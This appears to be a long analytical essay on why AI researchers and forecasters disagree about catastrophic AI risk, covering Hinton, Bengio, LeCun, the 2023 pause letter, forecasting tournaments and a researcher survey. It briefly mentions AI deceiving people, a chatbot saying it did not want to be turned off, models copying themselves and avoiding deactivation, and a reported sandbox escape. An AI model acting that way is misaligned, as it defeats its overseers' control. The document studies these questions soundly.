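Hinton changed his mind faster. He had thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and for most of his career he had regarded artificial neural networks as poor imitations of the brain. *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023) reports that in spring 2023 Hinton told MIT Technology Review he had "suddenly switched" his views. He had just resigned from Google so that he could talk about the dangers.

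The switch rested on a comparison between digital computers and brains. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, numbers that set the strength of each connection. Because the network is digital, engineers can run many exact copies of it at once. Each copy processes different material and calculates how its weights should change. The copies then pool those changes, so each ends up with what all of them learned.

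People can't share what they learn by copying connection strengths, because no two brains have the same wiring. A physicist has to put what she has learned into words, and her students have to rebuild it in their own heads. Bengio, who accepts the argument, puts the speed of spoken language at 39 bits per second.

Hinton estimated that the technology behind ChatGPT has between 500 billion and a trillion connections. A model with a trillion connections, each stored as 16 bits, has 16 trillion bits of weights. A data link that carries 100 billion bits per second could send them to another computer in under three minutes. Sending them at the speed of speech would take about 13,000 years. This comparison exaggerates the machines' advantage, because a teacher passes on a conclusion, not the state of every connection in her brain. But roughly speaking, a thousand copies of a network can each study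 a different subject and then all know a thousand subjects, which people can't do.

Hinton also noted that the human brain has about 100 trillion connections, far more than the models, yet GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person. He suggested that it might have a better learning algorithm than the brain. But GPT-4 had trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so the amount it knew doesn't show that it learned more from each page. Hinton answered the old complaint that neural networks learn slowly by saying that a trained model can pick up a new task quickly, much as a trained physicist absorbs a new result faster than a schoolchild does. On that view, only the initial training is slow, and people need that too.

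If Hinton is right about copying, machines that learned as well as people would soon know far more than people. The argument for catastrophe also needs the premises about conflicting goals and loss of control, and someone could accept what he said about copying but reject those. Some of the dangers he raised in those interviews didn't involve machine goals. He worried that people would use AI to sway elections, and that Vladimir Putin would build intelligent robots to kill Ukrainians.

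### Hinton's regret

Hinton told The New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with the usual excuse that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. Regret of this kind depends on already believing that the work is dangerous, so it is unlikely to be the source of his pessimism, and the copying argument doesn't rely on it.

Hinton's excuse is more informative than his regret because it shows an alternative to denial. Identity threat gives a researcher a motive to deny the danger, but Hinton accepted the danger and played down his own part in it instead. A researcher could also recover his self-respect by warning others. Anyone who predicts that identity threat will make builders complacent therefore has to explain why they would choose denial over these alternatives. The excuse also fits badly with the wish to matter, since a man who wanted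 above all to feel important would be unlikely to describe himself as replaceable.

His resignation can't show whether leaving a company changes people's minds, because he had changed his already.

At the end of December 2025, Hinton told CNN that he was probably more worried than when he left Google, because AI had progressed even faster than he'd expected, particularly at reasoning and at deceiving people. His reasons were again claims about what AI systems can do.

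### What changed Bengio's mind

Bengio gave the most detailed account of the three, and only he tried to explain why he hadn't worried earlier. He had read a draft of *Human Compatible* (2019), in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that people could lose control of machines whose objectives don't match their own. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), Bengio wrote that he had understood the argument intellectually but hadn't taken in what it meant for him or his career. He carried on with his work, "somehow looking the other way", and still thought that AI research was good on balance and that regulation could deal with the harms.

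When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more and more impressed. He had long believed, and had written in his papers, that neural networks lacked something they would need for deliberate reasoning. But GPT-4 reasoned noticeably better than ChatGPT, and he thought its makers had probably changed nothing fundamental, only used more computing power and more or better training data. He had also spent over two years on a method of his own that might close the remaining gap. He had previously thought human-level AI would take decades or centuries, but he now concluded, with 90% confidence, that it was 5 to 20 years away.

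Bengio's worry grew over the winter and spring. He signed the open letter calling for a pause on more powerful systems, read more about AI safety, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. By his own account, his forecast changed before he became afraid. But he was already concerned when he did this reading, and concern may have influenced what he read and how he reacted to it. His conclusion about control is the part of his case that fear could most easily have affected. Other researchers could still refute it by demonstrating a method that works.

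TIME interviewed Bengio in August 2023 and described his reaction to ChatGPT as "visceral". He compared the experience to thinking you have acted well all your life and then hearing that you've been building a bomb that will kill everyone. He also wrote about his 20-month-old grandson, and said that on some days he wished he could brush the thoughts away.

The BBC reported in May 2023 that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. He denies ever saying so. He did say that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built their careers and identities around doing something useful. The headline presented a remark about changing one's mind as personal despair, so it is poor evidence that pessimists are distressed.

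Bengio told TIME that he and Hinton had come to very similar conclusions without talking to each other, and both estimated that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away. This makes it less likely that one of them absorbed the other's opinion. But their judgments weren't fully independent, because they had been colleagues for decades, shared a theory of how intelligence works, and were reacting to the same few products. If one of them drew the wrong conclusion from ChatGPT about how close human-level AI was, the other probably did too.

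In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. In January 2026 he said this work had made him much more optimistic. He now believed he had found a way to make AI safe, so his optimism is roughly what one would expect if he had been pessimistic because he thought nobody knew how to control an AI agent. A critic could reply that he became hopeful just when the hope depended on his own project.

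### Self-image as a reason to dismiss the risk

Bengio thinks the same thing that held him back also holds back many of his colleagues. Researchers want to see themselves as good people who do useful work, so it is painful to think that the work may be very destructive. He thinks human nature leads them to brush the thought aside or take comfort in reassuring arguments. Bengio is describing motivated reasoning caused by a threat to identity.

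I find his evidence for it thinner than his confession makes it sound.

 

In 2019 Bengio believed that human-level AI was decades or centuries off, that the systems in his own lab were hopeless compared with people, and that nobody could design safety mechanisms for machines of an unknown kind. A researcher with those beliefs could carry on working without being in denial. He changed his behaviour within months of changing his forecast, so his self-image can't have held him back very strongly. The main sign of denial is his memory of having looked the other way, but someone who has changed sides may be too ready to see his old view as a failure of nerve.

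Bengio applies the idea to everyone, including himself. He asks people on both sides to examine the emotions behind their certainty, and objects to confident predictions of doom as much as to ridicule. He also gives an example of a disagreement that needs no psychological explanation, since two experts can agree about the odds and still look like an optimist and an alarmist. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10% and thought the conservative thing was to play it down, while Leo Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions.

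### LeCun and the limits of comparison

Yann LeCun won the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and has as much reason as they do to be proud of neural networks, but he has never shared their alarm. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made Steven Pinker's point that the urge to dominate comes from evolution. When Russell pressed him on instrumental convergence in an online exchange that year, LeCun answered that designers would build in safeguards. In June 2023 he told reporters that the idea of AI taking over the world was "preposterously ridiculous".

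Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all built the technology, so a threatened identity can't be enough to produce dismissal, and expertise can't be enough to produce alarm. The comparison can't show much more than that, because the three differ in too many other ways. LeCun worked for Meta in 2023, while Hinton had just left Google and Bengio had always preferred a university. LeCun's salary might explain his view, but three people are too few to separate the effect of a salary from that of temperament or scientific opinion.

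LeCun's scientific disagreement with Hinton and Bengio could explain much of why he doesn't share their fear. He holds that language models lack an understanding of the physical world and the ability to plan, and that more computing power won't supply either. Bengio believed something similar about reasoning until GPT-4 came out. If LeCun is right, the systems that frightened Hinton and Bengio are a detour, and engineers will have time to make their successors safe. LeCun also has a stake in being right, because he researches an alternative to these systems. But Bengio had a stake in his earlier view too, and he still abandoned it.

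LeCun left Meta around the end of 2025 without adopting the view of his fellow Turing laureates, Hinton and Bengio. This is only weak evidence against the idea that his job at Meta was keeping him calm, because he left to start his own AI company.

### Experiments on emotion and risk

Fear could still raise people's estimates without their noticing, so first-person accounts can't establish whether it did. Psychologists have tested the general idea by changing people's moods and then asking them about risks.

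In 1983 Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had students read short newspaper-style reports, some of which described a tragic death, and then estimate how often people died from various causes. Students who had read about a death gave higher estimates. Their estimates rose as much for unrelated risks as for similar ones, which surprised Johnson and Tversky, who had expected a story about a fatal fire to mainly raise estimates for fires. A happy story lowered estimates by a comparable amount. This suggests that people's estimates depended partly on their mood, even though they thought they were relying on what they knew.

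Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner showed in 2001 that fear and anger, though both unpleasant, affect people's expectations differently. In some of their studies they measured how fearful or angry people generally were, and in another they induced the emotion by having people write about things that frightened or angered them. Frightened people were pessimistic about what would happen to them, while angry people were optimistic and made estimates more like those of happy people. Lerner and Keltner attributed this to the sense of uncertainty and lack of control that comes with fear, and the sense of certainty and control that comes with anger.

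Later work mostly supports a link between fear and pessimism. Lerner and three colleagues repeated the comparison with nearly 1,000 Americans in the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and again found that fear raised estimates of risk and anger lowered them. In 2000, David DeSteno and colleagues found a narrower effect than Johnson and Tversky had. Sadness raised estimates mainly for sad events and anger mainly for infuriating ones, and the bias wasn't inevitable. In 2020, Shelby Wake, Jolie Wormwood and Ajay Satpute combined results from 68 samples and found an average correlation of 0.22 between fear and caution, which meant either avoiding risks or judging them to be higher. The correlation varied a lot between studies, and its average size accounts for only about 5% of the variation between people. Some of the studies measured fear without inducing it, so part of the correlation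 may reflect people who were afraid because they saw a risk.

Applying this to AI experts takes some guesswork, because the participants were mostly students and members of the public who were asked many questions they had never studied. An expert who has spent years on a question might rely less on mood. But nobody has good statistics on AI-caused extinction, so mood could affect estimates of that risk more than estimates of the risk of house fires. I think it's plausible that mood slightly shifts some experts' estimates, but it couldn't produce the gap between LeCun's near-zero and Roman Yampolskiy's 99%.

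The finding about anger is also relevant to experts who aren't worried, though critics who attribute the pessimists' views to fear rarely consider it. Some of the unworried experts are plainly irritated by talk of extinction, which they see as hype or as a distraction from present harms. If Lerner and Keltner's result applies here, that irritation could make them underestimate the danger, just as fear could make the pessimists overestimate it.

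### Distress among people who work on AI safety

The evidence on how many people in AI safety are distressed is largely anecdotal. One source is a published conversation between Joep Meindertsma, who founded the campaign group PauseAI, and Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist who also does research on AI governance. Ivanov has several clients from the AI safety community, and says most of them are anxious about existential risk. Some fear for their children, some fear dying young, and some fear an eternity of suffering. Others are so anxious that they can't work, which makes them more anxious. Because these people all sought therapy, we can't tell from them how common such anxiety is.

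Meindertsma and Ivanov, both pessimists, admit that they find it easier to spot coping mechanisms in the other camp. Meindertsma lists two: denying the problem and deciding that it would be fine for machines to replace us. He puts himself and Ivanov in a third group, who cope by taking action.

His own history does not fit the idea that fear produces the belief. He thought about AI safety for seven years without feeling scared. He became frightened only after seeing GPT-4 and deliberately picturing how things could go wrong in his own life, and then he cried every few days for about two months. He suspects that the field attracts people who can think about terrible possibilities without feeling much. If so, its researchers may be calmer than their estimates of the risk suggest.

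Other anecdotes suggest the same thing. One newcomer to the field asked about 30 people who worked on existential risk how they experienced the threat. Those who seemed undeterred gave reasons such as grim determination, a sense of duty or the excitement of an epic challenge. The last reason sounds like the wish to matter, but it explains how they kept going, not why they believed in the danger. The newcomer was also looking for people who coped well, so we can learn as little about the average person in the field from this sample as from Ivanov's clients.

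Ivanov is a better example of someone driven by fear. He had panic attacks in 2022 after reading a conversation in which LaMDA, a Google language model, appeared to say that it had feelings and didn't want to be turned off. He describes himself as somewhat anxious by nature and thinks this contributes to his urge to work on AI risk. Later, when he was ill for a couple of months, he noticed that he was hardly thinking about the risk, though he doesn't say he had come to believe it was smaller.

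## Why experts signed the 2023 pause letter and why forecasters still disagreed

Bengio was already worried about losing control of AI when he signed the open letter of March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, had drafted the letter, which asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 50,000 people signed within two months. Many of them signed for reasons other than fear of catastrophe, so a psychological explanation of that fear wouldn't apply to the whole group.

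### What the signatories wanted

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, two computer science students at MIT, emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory from their university. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and held 21 interviews. They wrote the paper for a course, without peer review, and admit that the sample was very small and biased. Respondents included AI experts such as Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, but also law professors, executives and a professor in a psychiatry department.

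Almost none of them had much hope of a pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, disagreed with "almost every line" of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought it asked for the wrong thing for the wrong reasons, but saw that its famous signatories would attract attention. One anonymous signatory hadn't read all of it.

Most of the experts who signed the letter wanted to influence regulators, companies or the public. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist in Bristol, said that a thousand signatures wouldn't make a difference but regulators would. Peter Reiner, a professor in a psychiatry department, thought the letter gave companies an excuse to be cautious when their rivals weren't. Others hoped the public would start paying attention.

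According to Struckman and Kupiec, a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. They give no count, and they take their description of that scenario from one anonymous respondent, but the interviews also suggest this. Most interviewees brought up job losses. Others mentioned propaganda, better phishing emails, cloned voices in fake kidnappings, weapons, people growing attached to chatbots, and a few companies becoming more powerful than most countries. Many blamed these problems on companies releasing systems whose inner workings nobody understood. Winfield called this "bad engineering" and asked people to imagine a railway run that way.

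A few remarks touch on the proposed psychological drivers. Samuel Tenka, a PhD student at MIT, said that the automation of creative work felt personal because he wrote and did mathematics, and that he felt "vaguely threatened". This is perceived loss of relevance, but he was talking about jobs. Reiner was excited that AI would make people reflect on no longer being the most intelligent beings around, the same prospect that made Hofstadter miserable. Barto remembered enjoying it when his early learning systems did something unexpected, but said this seemed less cool once the public was using such systems.

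The clearest case of regret came from someone who hadn't signed. Yu-Ting Kuo, a former Microsoft vice president, told the students that his team had been excited to make facial recognition widely available in 2015 and hadn't considered that governments might use it against their citizens. He used to say technology was neutral, and now calls that "my excuse". His regret was about misuse he believed had happened, and it didn't lead him to predict extinction.

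### Why a signature is a poor measure

The letter proposed a policy that people could support at very different levels of P(doom). James Koppel, a programming specialist who was extremely worried about extinction, argued that even a 1% chance was enough reason not to build more powerful systems. Vardi signed because of present dangers and declined to say whether doomsday was coming. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic people in the field, refused to sign because he thought its proposal was too weak. A researcher who used signatures to identify catastrophic pessimists would therefore have included Vardi and missed Yudkowsky.

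The students' questionnaires couldn't correct this. People rated, for example, whether AI would do more good than harm and whether misaligned AI was a greater concern than malicious use, but the students never asked them for a probability of catastrophe. The interviews also took place after weeks of public argument over the letter. Most interviewees spoke under their own names and approved what the students wrote about them, so some may have played down fears that critics were mocking.

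For the same reason, a study that found signatories to be more anxious than other researchers would provide little evidence about P(doom). Anxious people might just be more willing to sign open letters.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute had already collected probabilities and arguments in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT's release. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes two groups among the 169 participants. The 80 experts studied AI, nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. The other 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions.

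The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams drawn only from their own group. The organisers then combined experts and superforecasters in mixed teams, and finally showed each team the work of another. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive reasoning that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasts for distant dates such as 2100 could not be checked in time to award prizes, so on those questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what other forecasters would say.

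| Median probability by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The AI experts thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and months of paid debate barely changed this gap. Yet the two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years.

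Observers quickly offered explanations. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Another participant, Peter McCluskey, hadn't noticed anyone with substantial machine learning expertise, although the institute says its experts included well-published AI researchers. Other readers blamed the experts, saying they spent too much time with people who shared their worldview.

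Selection could also have produced much of the gap. The experts gave higher estimates than the superforecasters for every extinction risk in the tournament, including nuclear war and engineered diseases, although the difference was largest for AI. People who expect disasters may be more likely to make a career of studying them. The superforecasters had also been selected, for their accuracy on past questions. In one large comparison of superforecasters with other forecasters, the average question stayed open for 214 days, and predicting little change over such a short time is usually right. People who became superforecasters this way may also predict little change when asked about the rest of the century.

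### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

The institute then tested whether the two sides disagreed only because they misunderstood each other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, brought together 11 "concerned" participants and 11 "sceptics" in April and May 2023. The concerned were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament.

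The sceptics read essays on why AI might be dangerous, and most also questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Everyone debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could state the other's best arguments well.

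The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that lasted at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Even that small movement owed little to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said it was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because he or she saw a shift in public opinion in a recent statement by leading figures. So the kind of public alarm that the letter's signatories had hoped to create made some pessimists less pessimistic. This fits poorly with the fear explanation, which would more naturally predict that a spring full of frightening headlines would raise their estimates, although nobody measured how frightened they were.

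Rosenberg and colleagues also found that people were poor at predicting what would change their minds. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but several later changed their estimates substantially because of political attention.

### How much events before 2030 could settle

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 candidate "cruxes", questions whose answers, usually by 2030, would change somebody's estimate for 2100. The best one for reducing disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could acquire resources, plan how to copy themselves, and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory.

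The calculation is easiest to follow for one pair, a sceptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current probability of catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Probability if METR finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Probability if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |
| Chance that METR finds them | 15% | 31.5% | |

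The researchers combined the two forecasts in the last row into a single chance of about 22%. Weighting a gap of 30.3 points by 22% and one of 19.2 points by 78% gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues estimated the reduction at about 5% of the disagreement.

If METR did find these abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more. Their expected disagreement shrinks because METR probably won't find the abilities, which would make Yael less worried. The reported sandbox escape of July 2026 is relevant evidence, but an escape alone doesn't meet all three conditions.

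The effect is small partly because a consistent forecaster can't expect to become more worried on average. If she did, she should already have raised her estimate. So someone whose estimate is 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance that it will ever reach 1%, since 10% of 1% is 0.1%. For the same reason, Blake and Yael can expect to move closer only because they disagree about how likely METR is to find the abilities. If they agreed on that, the possible increases and decreases in the gap between their estimates would cancel out.

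The median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if METR found the abilities, but gave such a finding only a 1% chance. The sceptics generally wanted to see AI systems do something dangerous before they would trust a theory that they might.

These conditional forecasts are also shaky. One question was what people would conclude if AI systems killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. When the concerned participants spent about ten minutes on it, such events were among the things that would alarm them most, but after about an hour, the median participant said the events would lower the estimate. Individual answers in the longer exercise ranged from 6% to 90%.

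### The longer-term assumptions

Almost everyone expected AI to become very capable. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

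The sceptics expected the delay partly because they thought that the last few per cent of tasks might resist automation for a long time, as they have with self-driving cars, and that robots would lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

The two sides gave much more similar answers when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a severe fall in human wellbeing.

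| Median probability that AI causes at least one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The rows don't add up exactly because each is a separate median. A sceptic who gives a 30% chance of disaster within a thousand years is hardly complacent about AI, and several sceptics said that even a 1% risk was far too high. If a survey covers only this century, a difference in expected timing looks like a difference in optimism.

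The groups disagreed about more than timing. They differed on how readily AI systems would develop goals that led them to kill people, whether an advanced system could kill everyone, and how well society would respond to early signs of danger. They also estimated the risk in different ways. Teshi, a concerned participant, noticed that sceptics listed the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplied their probabilities to get a low number. Teshi's own side did the same with the things that must go right for humanity to survive.

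If five things must all go wrong for humanity to die out, and each has a 50% chance, the risk of extinction is about 3%, but if five things must all go right for humanity to survive, with the same chances, the risk is about 97%. Both calculations are correct, so forecasters' estimates depend on which assumption they think is right. Temperament could influence that judgement, but so could training or a reading of history. Concerned forecasters pointed out that many large mammals died out when humans arrived, while sceptics replied that the world usually changes slowly.

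### What the two sides thought of each other

Seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group, while one sceptic and three of the concerned were dissatisfied.

Blake was the most willing to explain the other side psychologically. Blake wrote that the concerned spent too much time in "silos that lack ideological diversity", a version of the idea that experts get their pessimism from the people around them. Blake also thought they found disastrous futures much easier to imagine than harmless ones, and called this a "bias towards catastrophe". Another sceptic, Ash, wondered whether his or her own doubts about robots came from knowing too well how often machines break down. That experience could be a source of bias, but it might also be good evidence for the doubts.

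The forecasts offer a better clue about peer influence. Participants considered what they would think if at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Nate Soares and Paul Christiano, halved their estimates of catastrophe by 2030. The median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, one of the largest changes in the study, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried.

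So both groups expected to follow people like themselves, the sceptics as much as the pessimists. This could be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it is more likely a reasonable inference that if careful people you trust have changed their minds, they have probably learned something.

The researchers also speculated that the sceptics might have more conscientious personalities, because they put in more hours, met more deadlines and answered more emails. But the organisers had picked the sceptics partly for their careful work in the previous tournament, so their diligence may reflect recruitment more than scepticism. Some early readers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. Rosenberg (2025) later presented the collaboration in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, published in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

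### Who was right about AI progress

By the middle of 2025, the institute could check some of the tournament's short-term forecasts. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on 38 questions and found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. But as *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains, those questions covered renewable energy, carbon capture and weapons as well as AI, so similar overall accuracy doesn't mean the groups predicted AI equally well.

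The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated how soon an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the best school-age mathematicians. The experts had expected it in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute said recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress more broadly.

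The Olympiad forecasts are some evidence against a common version of the fear explanation, which is that fear made experts exaggerate what AI could do. If it had, they should have predicted advances too early. The group that was more worried about extinction made the more accurate forecast, but its date was still five years too late. One question can't settle this, and an expert could judge AI's abilities accurately but still exaggerate its dangers.

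The Olympiad tests only forecasts of what AI will be able to do. An estimate of extinction also depends on a judgement of what will happen once AI can do it, so the result doesn't show that the more worried group is also right about extinction. In the follow-up study, the sceptics already gave a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100. If catastrophe requires such AI, their 0.12% estimate implies a risk of about 0.13% once it exists, so becoming certain that it will arrive would raise their overall estimate only to that level. The concerned group's figures imply a risk of about 23% once powerful AI exists, and nobody has scored a forecast of what happens after that point.

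An ordinary track record also can't easily show which of the tournament's two extinction estimates is more accurate. Suppose one group gave each of 38 independent disasters a 3% chance and the other gave each a 0.38% chance. The probability that none would happen is about 31% under the first group's forecasts and about 87% under the second's. If none did happen, a listener who began undecided should favour the second group by less than three to one, even after 38 trials, and extinction offers only one.

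Short-term accuracy is relevant because faster progress leaves less time to make AI systems safe. The institute's standing panel of experts, for example, put the risk of mass death five times higher if progress to 2030 was rapid. But that estimate is also a judgement about consequences, and accurate benchmark forecasts don't validate it.

Some of the sceptics' reasons depended on progress being slow. One sceptic, James, argued that human-level AI was much harder than experts thought and would take longer. Results since then are a good reason to trust that argument less, but they don't bear directly on another of his arguments, that it would be very hard to kill everyone.

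## What distinguishes worried researchers from unworried ones

In the forecasting studies, debate barely changed either side's views. But most of the unworried participants were superforecasters, so those studies can't explain why some AI researchers worry and others don't. Field put that question to researchers. He thinks many unworried researchers have never encountered the arguments for worrying, which isn't one of the usual psychological drivers.

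### Field's survey

Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 replied. Most of those he wrote to had published at NeurIPS. The rest included about 100 PhD students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, where he ran the study.

Participants first rated how well they knew eight technical terms, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Four were ordinary machine learning terms, such as logistic regression (a basic method for sorting data into categories). The other four were AI safety terms: the alignment problem, instrumental convergence, scalable oversight (ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors) and coherent extrapolated volition (the idea that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed).

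Participants then rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field wrote the statements by having a language model extract objections from 42 of Gates's interviews with AI researchers, then rewording the nine most common. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement (shortened) | Share who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
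|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare that matters morally | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
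| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

These answers don't split researchers cleanly into worried and unworried. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought people overstate them, at least 20% agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since someone who puts the risk at 3% can think it deserves attention and that people who say 50% are exaggerating. The nine statements didn't require respondents to estimate a probability, so "overstated" may mean different things to different respondents.

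### The seven safety researchers

The gap between 1.57 and 3.27 on the "overstated" statement is the survey's most striking result, but it comes from very few people. Field doesn't give the group sizes, though his averages suggest them. The average of seven whole-number ratings must be a whole number divided by seven, and all nine safety averages fit this pattern (for example, 1.57 is 11/7 and 4.71 is 33/7). The industry averages fit a group of 14 in the same way.

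His percentages imply similar group sizes. They give whole numbers of people if 86 respondents stated their job, but not if all 111 did. With 86, there would be 57 academics, 14 people in industry, 8 safety researchers and 7 others. The two estimates for the safety group differ by one, perhaps because someone skipped the statements.

There were only seven safety researchers, so if one had switched from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", their average would have risen from 1.57 to 2.14. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, which is about three and a half times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference between groups this small). Field writes that most of the safety researchers in his sample came from the Cambridge fellowship, so they had probably read similar things and talked to each other. Their average is therefore better evidence of opinion within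 that programme than among safety researchers in general.

The difference between academics and industry staff is only 0.30 points, less than its standard error, so it could easily be chance. The survey therefore can't confirm or rule out that people who build AI play down the danger to protect their self-image. Industry respondents were the least inclined to call safety work a waste of time, slightly less than even the safety researchers. People who felt accused by the safety field might be expected to judge it more harshly.

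### Who knows the terms

Field writes in his abstract that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but his results show that at least 37% had. The 21% are those who said they knew the concept well or fairly well. In his table of unfamiliar concepts, 63% had either never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the other 37% knew at least a little about it. The full share who had heard of it is that 37% plus those who had only heard of it.

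Many researchers were also unfamiliar with concepts outside safety. About 43% were equally unfamiliar with empirical risk minimization, a basic idea in the theory of machine learning, and 41% with Markov random fields, a way of representing how variables depend on one another. AI research has many branches, and people forget or never learn what their own branch doesn't use.

People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Half of the respondents agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation, which is close to what instrumental convergence means, and at least some of them must have been among the 63% who barely knew the term. The familiarity questions tested vocabulary, and Field relied on respondents to rate their own knowledge.

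Still, experts who knew AI safety terms answered somewhat differently. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that unfamiliarity is strongly linked to lower concern, but the correlation of −0.23 for instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5% of the variation between people.

The seven safety researchers could have produced most of even that correlation. Suppose they scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, and that familiarity was unrelated to concern among everyone else. With a plausible spread of familiarity scores, the correlation across the whole sample would still be about −0.17. Field could check this by recalculating without the safety researchers, but he doesn't report doing so.

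### Tools and agents

Field thinks the experts hold one of two world views. In one, AI is a controllable tool. People who agreed that future AIs will have no goals of their own tended to agree that the risks are overstated and that people can always switch an AI off, and they wanted AGI sooner. In the other, AI is an uncontrollable agent. Those who expected self-preservation drives to emerge tended to think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

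The correlations are real, but the method doesn't justify calling them two world views. Field drew his network of beliefs using the statements with the strongest correlations, and linked two statements only if their correlation was at least 0.25. Picking the strongest links makes any set of opinions look more tightly organised than it is. He also grouped statements, not people, so he can't say how many experts belong to each camp or hold a mixture of views.

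Some of these beliefs also follow from others. A person who thinks AI will never have goals of its own has no reason to fear that it will resist shutdown, and so has good reason to find the warnings overstated. Calm, unbiased people would form the same clusters if they disagreed about whether AI will have its own goals. So the clusters don't show that people hold these beliefs out of loyalty to a camp, although Field mentions in his abstract that the online debate has begun to turn tribal.

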